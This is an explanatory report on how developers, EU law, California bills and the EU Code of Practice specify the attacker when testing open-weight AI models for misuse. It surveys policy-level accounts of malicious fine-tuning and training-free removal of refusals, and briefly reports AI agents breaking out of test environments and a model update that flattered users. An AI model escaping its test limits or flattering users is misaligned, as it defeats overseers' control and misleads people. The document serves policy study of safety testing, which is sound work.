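# How safety frameworks and regulators specify the attacker for open-weight model testing

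## What a test must assume about the attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. The weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone who has them has the working model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", although most developers keep back the training data and training code. Researchers with little money can study and adapt open-weight models, and users can run them without sending private data to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

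A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. A capability evaluation measures how well the model performs tasks relevant to a particular harm, such as troubleshooting virology experiments or finding flaws in software. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most the model can do. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back the release. Developers set their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they take when a model reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Some of these companies also weigh marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make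 possible.

The results of a test depend on who is assumed to be misusing the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reviews the main evaluation methods and finds that each assumes an attacker, or "threat actor". Automated question sets are easy to repeat, but they poorly imitate a person who tries, fails and asks again. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, so the results depend on who they are and what resources they get. In an uplift trial, testers compare a group that has the model with a group that has only ordinary internet search. In one such trial from March 2026, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices without them. That trial doesn't show how much the models would help working virologists.

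The attacker's budget also affects results. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, in which models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when testers let them generate more text. Earlier tests with small budgets had therefore probably understated what an attacker willing to pay for more text could achieve. Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the assumed attacker. Two developers who assume different attackers start from different baselines, so their estimates of "added" risk are not comparable, even if both use the same words.

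### What release changes

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights instead of serving the model from its own computers. Filters that block harmful requests and answers sit outside the model, so users who run it themselves can switch them off. Nobody can monitor use centrally, so the developer cannot spot abusers and close their accounts. Users can also alter the weights to remove refusals or add harmful abilities. Finally, the developer cannot undo a faulty release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

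These losses are partial, and how much protection remains depends on the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that filters shipped with a model still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misusers. Hosting sites can also delete a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

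The developer of a closed model can often correct a wrong guess about the attacker after release, but for an open-weight model the test before release is the last chance. That test has to cover anyone who might later obtain the weights, which is the reason to test the worst case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, says testers should measure the most a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by training them further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model comply with harmful requests or become better at harmful tasks. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model,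 gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Even a worst-case test must make assumptions about the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, and looks for the greatest damage that person could do. But full access does not determine how much money, data and patience the attacker has, and someone must choose limits for these before the testing can stop.

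### Alterations that need no training

Malicious fine-tuning is the best-studied threat, but a person running a model at home can often get past its refusals without any training, by manipulating its inputs or interfering with its internal representations. These attacks need the fewest resources, and they are left out when the attacker is described only by fine-tuning skill, such as the ability to retrain a model of a given size with a given number of processors.

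*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests this gap directly. The researchers took three small open-weight models, of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, and applied two families of alteration that require no training. Safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning stayed brittle, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because the safeguards suppress refused answers without removing the knowledge the model gained in its original training, so an attacker only needs to bring that knowledge out. The paper also predicts that attackers will try these efficient methods before fine-tuning, which seems right because people generally try the easier option first.

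Results from three small models are weak evidence about the largest ones. The simpler methods also don't replace fine-tuning, which can add knowledge a model lacked. Even so, a developer that specifies only "an attacker able to fine-tune" sets the skill requirement too high. Its testers may run only fine-tuning, and a model can pass even though someone with much less skill could get the harmful answers another way.

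A test can also overstate the danger. Some alterations make a model willing to answer anything but damage it so badly that its answers are of little use, and a test that only counts refusals would treat that model as dangerous. An attacker who wants to cause harm needs a working model, so *TamperBench* counts an alteration only if the model keeps its general abilities.

### The uplifted actor, the modifier and the weight thief

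Three kinds of malicious actor matter for open-weight models, and a description of one is a poor guide to the others. Policy texts often treat "malicious actors" as a single group.

A capability threshold concerns how much a model helps someone cause harm, and that person is the uplifted actor. If a framework sets its threshold at significant help to a novice, the novice is the uplifted actor. The modifier alters released weights to remove refusals or raise dangerous capability. The weight thief steals unreleased weights and is the attacker that security rules describe.

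Security researchers have described the attacker who steals model weights in the most detail. A 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ranks these thieves in five levels, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. In Zhang's summary, the second level is one person with good information-security skills, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. This scale doesn't suit tests of open-weight models, because it ranks people by their ability to break in, and anyone can download published weights. Theft matters only for closed models and for open-weight models before release, although Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

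The modifier is the easiest of the three to forget because closed models rarely have one. The developer holds the weights, and outsiders can retrain the model only if the developer sells that service. For an open-weight model, the modifier may also be the uplifted actor, as when a well-funded team retrains a model for its own use, but they are very often different people. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who change nothing and rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers working on a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any group alone, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

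10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies in formats that run on consumer hardware. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 redistributed them, and only 24 percent of the makers did both. Others made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models. After software automated the making of originals in November 2025, output rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338.

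These counts need some care because they refer to repositories, some of which may hold the same weights, and because 10a Labs used a language model to classify them. Of the 1,643 applications it found that used such models, it judged 25 percent explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but none of these numbers measures harm. Most of the altered models are also fairly small, and 41 percent have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A novice may be unable to run a stripped frontier model even if someone publishes one.

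A specification that names only the novice is inadequate because one person can modify a model and another can use it. Suppose a threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Testers recruit novices, give them the model as released, and find that it refuses, but this measures only what novices can do alone. In practice, a novice may use a copy that a far more skilled person altered months earlier, and needs no machine-learning skill to benefit from it. A faithful test would have a capable modifier prepare the model before novices use it.

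Deciding how capable that modifier should be is harder than it looks. A state laboratory could probably do more to a model than a hobbyist, but the laboratory has every reason to keep its copy secret, while hobbyists publish freely. The modifier who matters to the novice is the most skilled one willing to share, so the description must include motive as well as skill and money.

### What a complete specification states

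To specify a test, a description of the attacker has to cover eight things. Six correspond to attributes in Zhang's proposed taxonomy. The other two are the attacker's aim, added for the reason just given, and the attacker's data, added because Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining training examples limits attackers.

| Item | What the developer must decide | What it changes in the test |
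|---|---|---|
| Aim | What harm the attacker wants, and whether a modifier would share the altered copy | The tasks, and who uses the altered model |
| Machine-learning skill | Whether the attacker can write prompts, run published tools or retrain a model | The alterations testers attempt |
| Domain knowledge | What the attacker already knows about biology, chemistry or hacking | The choice of participants, and the steps on which they need help |
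| Money and compute | What the attacker can spend on training and on running the model | The size of training runs and the number of attempts |
| Time | Whether the attacker works for days or for many months | The length and number of sessions |
| Data | Which training examples the attacker can find, buy or produce | The material testers use for fine-tuning |
| Organisation | Whether the attacker works alone or in a team with divided roles | Individual testers or teams |
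| Access to other tools | Which documents, search engines, software and laboratories the attacker can use | What testers connect to the model |

For an open-weight model, the developer needs to fill in the list at least twice, once for the modifier and once for the uplifted actor. Zhang describes a lone graduate researcher in microbiology with several months to spare and under $1,000, and a criminal group of five with at least $50,000, a deadline within a week and little knowledge of its target. A one-word grade such as "moderately capable" might cover both, but they need different tests. The researcher already has the knowledge and might want help with planning, so a test should use participants with expertise. The group lacks knowledge, so its test should measure how far the model fills the gaps over a few intensive sessions.

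Omitting one item from the attacker's specification can reverse a test's result. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed material on biological threats from a model's training data. The institute says this can be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. A tester whose specification covers the attacker's skill, budget and training data but omits other tools might fine-tune the model, find that it still lacks the knowledge, and report that it is below the threshold. A second tester might assume that the attacker can also give the model a textbook or scientific paper to read. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtered model could then answer questions about biological threats effectively. Both testers would have measured correctly, but for different attackers. To Casper and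 colleagues' knowledge, nobody had directly tested in large models whether, on long, practical tasks, a model that reads about a subject can match one that learned it in training. The second tester therefore cannot work out the answer from the first tester's score.

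## "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" and other wordings in statutes

The European Union and California have both legislated on the misuse of powerful AI models, but neither described the attacker in nearly this much detail. The EU borrowed the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from product-safety law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that set a dollar threshold for modifications, but the governor vetoed it.

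### A phrase from product safety

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour could bring about. The cause can also be the system's interaction with other systems, including AI systems. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company or person that puts the system on the market under its own name.

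Standards committees had defined reasonably foreseeable misuse in almost the same words for 25 years before the AI Act. The definition appears in the 1999 edition of Guide 51, a manual for people who write safety standards, and Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, reproduces it in its entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013). The guide's third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), barely changes the definition, describing misuse as a use the supplier did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act replaces "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable" and adds interaction with other systems.

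The guide was written with ordinary customers in mind. A note to the definition lists the elderly, children and persons with disabilities as examples of users whose behaviour a supplier should predict. Elsewhere the guide tells committees to draw on "the collective experience of the end user population" and to consider vulnerable consumers, who often cannot understand a hazard. A supplier has to design for such people even if it feels they are using the product wrongly.

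In product safety, a designer who plans for the least capable user has usually covered everyone else. A heater that is safe around a small child, for example, is probably safe around an engineer. With a dangerous AI model, however, the most capable person is the hardest to stop. A developer that followed the product-safety approach would test for careless or curious users and miss the people most able to cause harm.

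Under the guide, the supplier identifies the product's likely users, including vulnerable ones, before assessing misuse. This is a useful step that the AI Act's definition lacks. For an open-weight model, the equivalent would be a written list of likely attackers.

### Malicious third parties in the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets EU safety requirements for machinery, addressed malicious acts a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. It uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the old sense, and where appropriate the instructions must warn against wrong uses that "experience has shown might occur". But a separate provision covers control systems, the hardware and software that govern how a machine behaves. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, these systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from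 third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software.

According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Stay safe and get compliant*, a trade-press article, companies must comply fully by 20 January 2027.

Lawyers could cite the machinery regulation on either side of an argument about whether "misuse" in the AI Act includes attacks. One side could argue that if "misuse" already included attacks, the drafters would not have needed separate words for malicious third parties. The other could respond that the drafters described malicious attempts as "reasonably foreseeable", so they plainly didn't think that malice makes conduct unforeseeable. The second inference is safer because it doesn't require guessing why the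 drafters added a provision. Neither is conclusive, since the machinery provision concerns outsiders who interfere with someone else's machine, while a person who modifies an open-weight model works on their own copy.

Even this explicit wording doesn't describe the attacker. An introductory paragraph calls for "proportionate measures" against malicious third parties, but a manufacturer still has to decide whether to prepare for amateurs or a professional sabotage team.

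### Systems, models and negative effects

The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" doesn't apply directly to the release of model weights. Point 13 covers the use of "an AI system", and downloaded weights become part of a system only when someone adds the software to run them. Article 9 applies the phrase to high-risk systems, whose providers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model separately, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many different systems. Such a model has no single intended purpose against which to define misuse.

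White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition relies on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines it. Point 12 seems to answer this, since it refers to the use "intended by the provider". That helps less with open-weight models, because one company may publish the weights and another may build a system with them, and the intended purpose is that of the system. If the model's developer bans weapons research in its licence, the ban doesn't by itself determine what counts as misuse of the other company's system.

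Even where the phrase applies, its requirements are limited. Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give a high-risk system specific additional training. The recital only encourages providers to consider such training.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act instead uses the concept of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers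 of these models to assess and mitigate such risks. However, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers following the Code of Practice decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

The change from "misuse" to "negative effects" makes it easier to argue that attackers are included. Point 13 requires foreseeable human behaviour and a use that departs from an intended purpose, whereas point 65 requires only that the effect be foreseeable, regardless of the developer's intentions or licence terms. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act states that "conditions of misuse" and the way a model is released influence systemic risks, and also mentions intentional misuse and the potential to remove guardrails. This comes close to describing a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals.

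But a small open-weight model far behind the leaders may lack the high-impact capabilities that the definition requires, and then these duties don't apply, however easily people can alter it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it, and that systemic risk has become a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". This criticism seems fair with regard to attackers, because Recital 110 lists factors that affect the risk but gives no scale for any of them.

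### Is deliberate fine-tuning for harm foreseeable?

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger retrains the model to help with a biological weapon. The argument that this was reasonably foreseeable misuse has four premises:

1. Retraining the model and using the result counts as a use of what the developer released.
2. That use departs from what the developer intended.
3. "Misuse" includes deliberate harm as well as carelessness.
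4. The developer could reasonably have foreseen that someone would do this.

People who publish model weights expect others to retrain them, and allowing this is one of the main reasons to release weights, so retraining is foreseeable. A developer might still argue that retraining creates a different product, for which someone else should answer. The AI Act gives this argument some support, because it has a separate term, "substantial modification", for certain changes to a system that its provider did not foresee or plan for in the original compliance assessment. But even if retraining is not a use of the model, asking the retrained copy for help with a weapon surely is.

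The premise that a biological attack departs from the model's intended purpose is usually easy to accept, because no developer advertises its model for that use. The premise is slightly weaker when a developer publishes weights with almost no documentation and a licence that permits everything, because under the Act, the intended purpose comes from the provider's own materials. A developer shouldn't be able to escape the definition by writing less, but the text leaves room to try. The systemic-risk definition avoids this problem.

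The history of the phrase supports both sides on whether it covers deliberate harm. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* gives a later version of the definition, with a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, attributes the same definition to ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for those devices. But misuse can be intentional without being meant to hurt anyone, as when a nurse knowingly skips a step to save time.

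The Johner Institute also describes "abnormal use", which includes sabotage, grossly negligent use and intentional disregard of safety information. It would cover a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms to avoid distracting the staff. If this well-meaning act is abnormal use, a bioterrorist's attack presumably is too. However, abnormal use may overlap with reasonably foreseeable misuse, and medical-device standards don't determine the meaning of the AI Act. For general-purpose models, Recital 110's mention of intentional misuse is better evidence, and it supports counting deliberate harm. For AI systems under point 13, it is less clear whether deliberate harm counts.

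10a Labs counted thousands of models with deliberately weakened safeguards, so anyone who publishes a capable model in 2026 would find it very hard to deny that the removal of its refusals was foreseeable. The dispute is about how specific the prediction has to be. Someone will almost certainly strip a popular model's refusals, but it is much less certain that someone will spend months retraining that particular model on data about pathogens. A developer could accept the first prediction and still reject the second, because there is no comparable public count of people doing such retraining.

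An attack can be rare and still be foreseeable. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a rare event with terrible consequences can still be a serious risk. It is better to give a rare attack a low probability in the assessment than to leave it out.

The argument therefore succeeds in substance, but it faces a problem under point 13 that is unrelated to foreseeability. The definition there covers systems, and the developer released a model. Point 65 does not raise this problem, and a deliberate attacker very probably counts under it.

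### A minimum without a maximum

For the most part, foreseeability determines whether an attacker counts but not how capable the attacker is. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" contains no figure for money or time, and no description of skill, data or tools. One developer might test against a hobbyist with free software and $200 of rented computing, while another tests against a professional team with $2 million and six months. Both attackers are foreseeable, so both developers can claim to have followed the wording, even though their results may differ enormously.

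The wording "reasonably foreseeable misuse" implies a minimum attacker, roughly someone who uses methods already in wide circulation. If thousands of people already use a method with free tools, any developer can foresee it. A company that tested only the unmodified model, on the theory that users wouldn't modify it, would have great difficulty defending that choice. The wording doesn't set a maximum attacker, because anyone can also foresee that a well-funded government might misuse a model. The word "reasonably" gives developers little basis for deciding how much of a government's effort to simulate.

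The minimum also rises with time. A technique that only specialists could use on release day may be a free download a year later. The European Union's machinery rules require manufacturers to eliminate risks throughout a product's "foreseeable lifetime". Copies of a model, unlike machines, can last indefinitely, so a developer that takes foreseeability seriously should also consider what attackers will be able to do long after release.

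The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leave the attacker's abilities as open as the AI Act does. Companies including Meta and Mistral AI, which have both released open-weight models, agreed to assess the risks of their models. Those assessments should consider how well safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". This wording omits "reasonably" and doesn't depend on a legal definition of intended purpose, so it covers models as well as systems.

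### SB 1047 and the $10 million limit

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a rare example of legislators putting a figure on how much modification a developer should be responsible for. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 1047* (2024), lists it as failed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 further operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. Below those thresholds, the fine-tuned model was meant to remain a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer was responsible.

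The clause on fine-tuned copies was badly drafted. It covers a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, the clause counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap alterations that people actually make. It is hard to believe that anyone wanted that, and the drafters probably meant the $10 million to describe the upper limit on computing power.

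The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* supports that reading. It describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and says that a person who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing has no obligations under the bill. The commentator Zvi makes the same point about fine-tuning in *Guide to SB 1047*. But the legal blog Inside Global Tech reported that a fine-tuned model counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations worth more than $10 million. That would make a fine-tuned derivative almost the same thing as a new covered model.

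| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Word-for-word reading | Reading in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Outside the clause on fine-tuned copies | Original developer responsible |
| Below 3×10^25 operations, more than $10 million | Original developer responsible | Original developer responsible |
| Above 3×10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither a fine-tuned derivative nor a new covered model | Original developer responsible |
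| Above 3×10^25 operations, more than $10 million | Person who fine-tuned it responsible | Person who fine-tuned it responsible |

The drafting problem matters less than it appears from the table because other clauses in the bill led to the same result. The bill also counted unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software as derivatives, with no price limit. A person who got past a model's refusals without any training would therefore have been the original developer's concern no matter how much they spent, and a cheaply fine-tuned copy might have counted as a derivative once someone combined it with other software.

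The limit on fine-tuning was also higher than $10 million in practice, at least according to the summary. Responsibility moved to the modifier only when the work exceeded both $10 million and 3×10^25 operations, so the original developer remained responsible for spending up to whichever limit was more expensive to reach. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two figures in the bill's main definition. Then 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, and the original developer is responsible for modifiers who spend up to about that much. The $10 million limit would become the higher one only after the price of computing had fallen by more than two thirds.

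Legislators added a dollar figure for fine-tuning late. An early version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, but set no limit on the modifier's resources. By June 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations, with no dollar figure. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also gave only the computing limit for fine-tuned derivatives.

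### Why a rule on responsibility limited the attacker

SB 1047's $10 million figure affected testing only indirectly, because the bill did not require developers to spend that amount attacking their own models. Under the bill, developers could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They also had to identify a testing procedure that evaluated the risk from derivatives, and to describe in detail how they assessed "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model tools or data.

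Together, these duties required a developer to consider what other people could do to its model. The definition of a derivative, which determined who was responsible for a modified copy, also set an upper limit on the attacker's budget. The developer had to consider an attacker with $50,000 or $5 million, but someone who spent $50 million on fine-tuning, enough to exceed both limits, would have made a new covered model and become responsible for it.

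The limit was imperfect because the testing procedure also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way, so a developer couldn't entirely ignore richer modifiers. Moving legal responsibility to the modifier also does little when the modifier is a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service that doesn't intend to obey Californian law.

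The limit also did not set a minimum for testing. The bill required "reasonable care", which could mean a modest fine-tuning run and an argument about what a larger one would add. A court could judge that care by comparing a company's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so if most developers tested against weak attackers, doing the same would start to look reasonable. Since Casper and colleagues found that developers rarely reported malicious fine-tuning tests, the standard would probably have started low. The bill also required annual independent audits from 2026 and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, which might have raised the standard over time.

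An auditor can check a computing bill much more easily than a claim that testers imitated a "moderately sophisticated" adversary. But SB 1047's price limit specified only one of the eight items on the list, and only as a maximum. It counted the cloud price of the computing used for fine-tuning and left out the cost of staff, data and laboratory work. Zhang's lone microbiologist and criminal group would both have fallen far below the limit, although they need quite different tests.

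The bill also defined an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can attack by cyber, physical and deceptive means. This is the bill's most detailed description of an attacker, but it mainly describes someone who steals model weights. It appears in the duty to protect models and derivatives from unauthorised access and tampering. That duty covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

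The other person appears in an exception, under which a harm didn't count if it came from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find in public sources without the model. This baseline for marginal risk was fairly demanding for developers, who could not use the exception if only an expert could assemble the information from scattered sources. The bill thus measured the thief by sophistication, the modifier by spending and the person receiving help against an ordinary member of the public, but it never combined them into one attacker for testers to imitate.

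### What replaced the price limit

California's next attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), relied on disclosure. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The act requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's limit on fine-tuned copies.

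The bill again used the language of foreseeability, this time to describe the risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property losses, and the enacted law keeps those words. One danger the law lists is a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This describes the quality of the help but not who receives it, so a developer still has to choose whether to test with novices or experts, and whether to alter the model before testing.

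Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The amended version closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law specifies the attacker's budget or skill level. A developer in California can therefore write a framework that assumes a weak attacker, follow it exactly and publish the result, and the statute doesn't define a stronger attacker for the state to judge the framework against.

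## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than the American laws in one respect by tying the strength of a test to the attacker. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must be at least as good at bringing out its model's abilities as the people who might misuse the model. But the company defines those people in its own risk scenario, and the Code does not require it to state how much money, time or skill they have.

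### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain paperwork, but according to the Arab48 news article *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

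The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

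The Code offers these providers one way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk. CSET considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cautions that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

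The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all release open-weight models, are not on the list. The law firm UGGC Avocats reports in *AI Act* that Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025 and that the Commission has promised closer checks on companies that don't sign. Non-signatories must still meet Article 55 if their models qualify, but they have not committed to the safety chapter's clause on attackers.

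The Code went through three drafts before the final version, which contains 40 measures by the count of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists its main aims as a more streamlined structure, clarification, essential detail and simplification. The last two aims conflict, and the final text covers the attacker very briefly, with only one sentence in the measure that governs risk scenarios.

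### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

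The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. They followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, according to etailment's German trade-press report *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

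These incidents involved AI agents that exceeded their limits, not people altering downloaded weights. But the Office could use the same powers to ask a provider which attacker it assumed in its tests, and why.

### How the provider chooses the attacker

A signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", and the signatory decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise. It does not list what a scenario must contain or require a description of the attacker.

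The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. The AI Office could use this definition to reject a scenario about "a malicious actor" that is too vague to design a test from. The definition is much less useful against a scenario that is precise but convenient for the provider, because it gives no reason to prefer a professional team to a lone hobbyist as the attacker.

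Other parts of the chapter narrow the choice a little. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers mainly matter for people who couldn't have carried out an attack before, but greater impact also matters for people who already could. A provider that describes only novices therefore leaves out part of the risk.

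Appendix 1.3.3 also lists sources of risk that signatories should consider, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", the release strategy, and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. The last two are about as close as the chapter comes to naming an attacker who modifies the model. Leaving out that attacker would be very hard to justify for an open-weight model, especially since Measure 3.1 has signatories gather evidence from outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews. But the appendix, like Recital 110 of the Act, lists factors without giving values for them, so a provider that considers "capacity" and concludes that it is low has done what the appendix requires.

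Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of underestimating the model. Examples include allowing more computing for each answer, connecting tools, improving prompts and fine-tuning. The scenario also determines part of the testing standard, because signatories must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the tools and software with which they expect people to use the model.

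This clause refers back to Measure 2.2, so the provider that writes the scenario also chooses the attacker. Two providers with identical models could both follow the clause while matching very different attackers.

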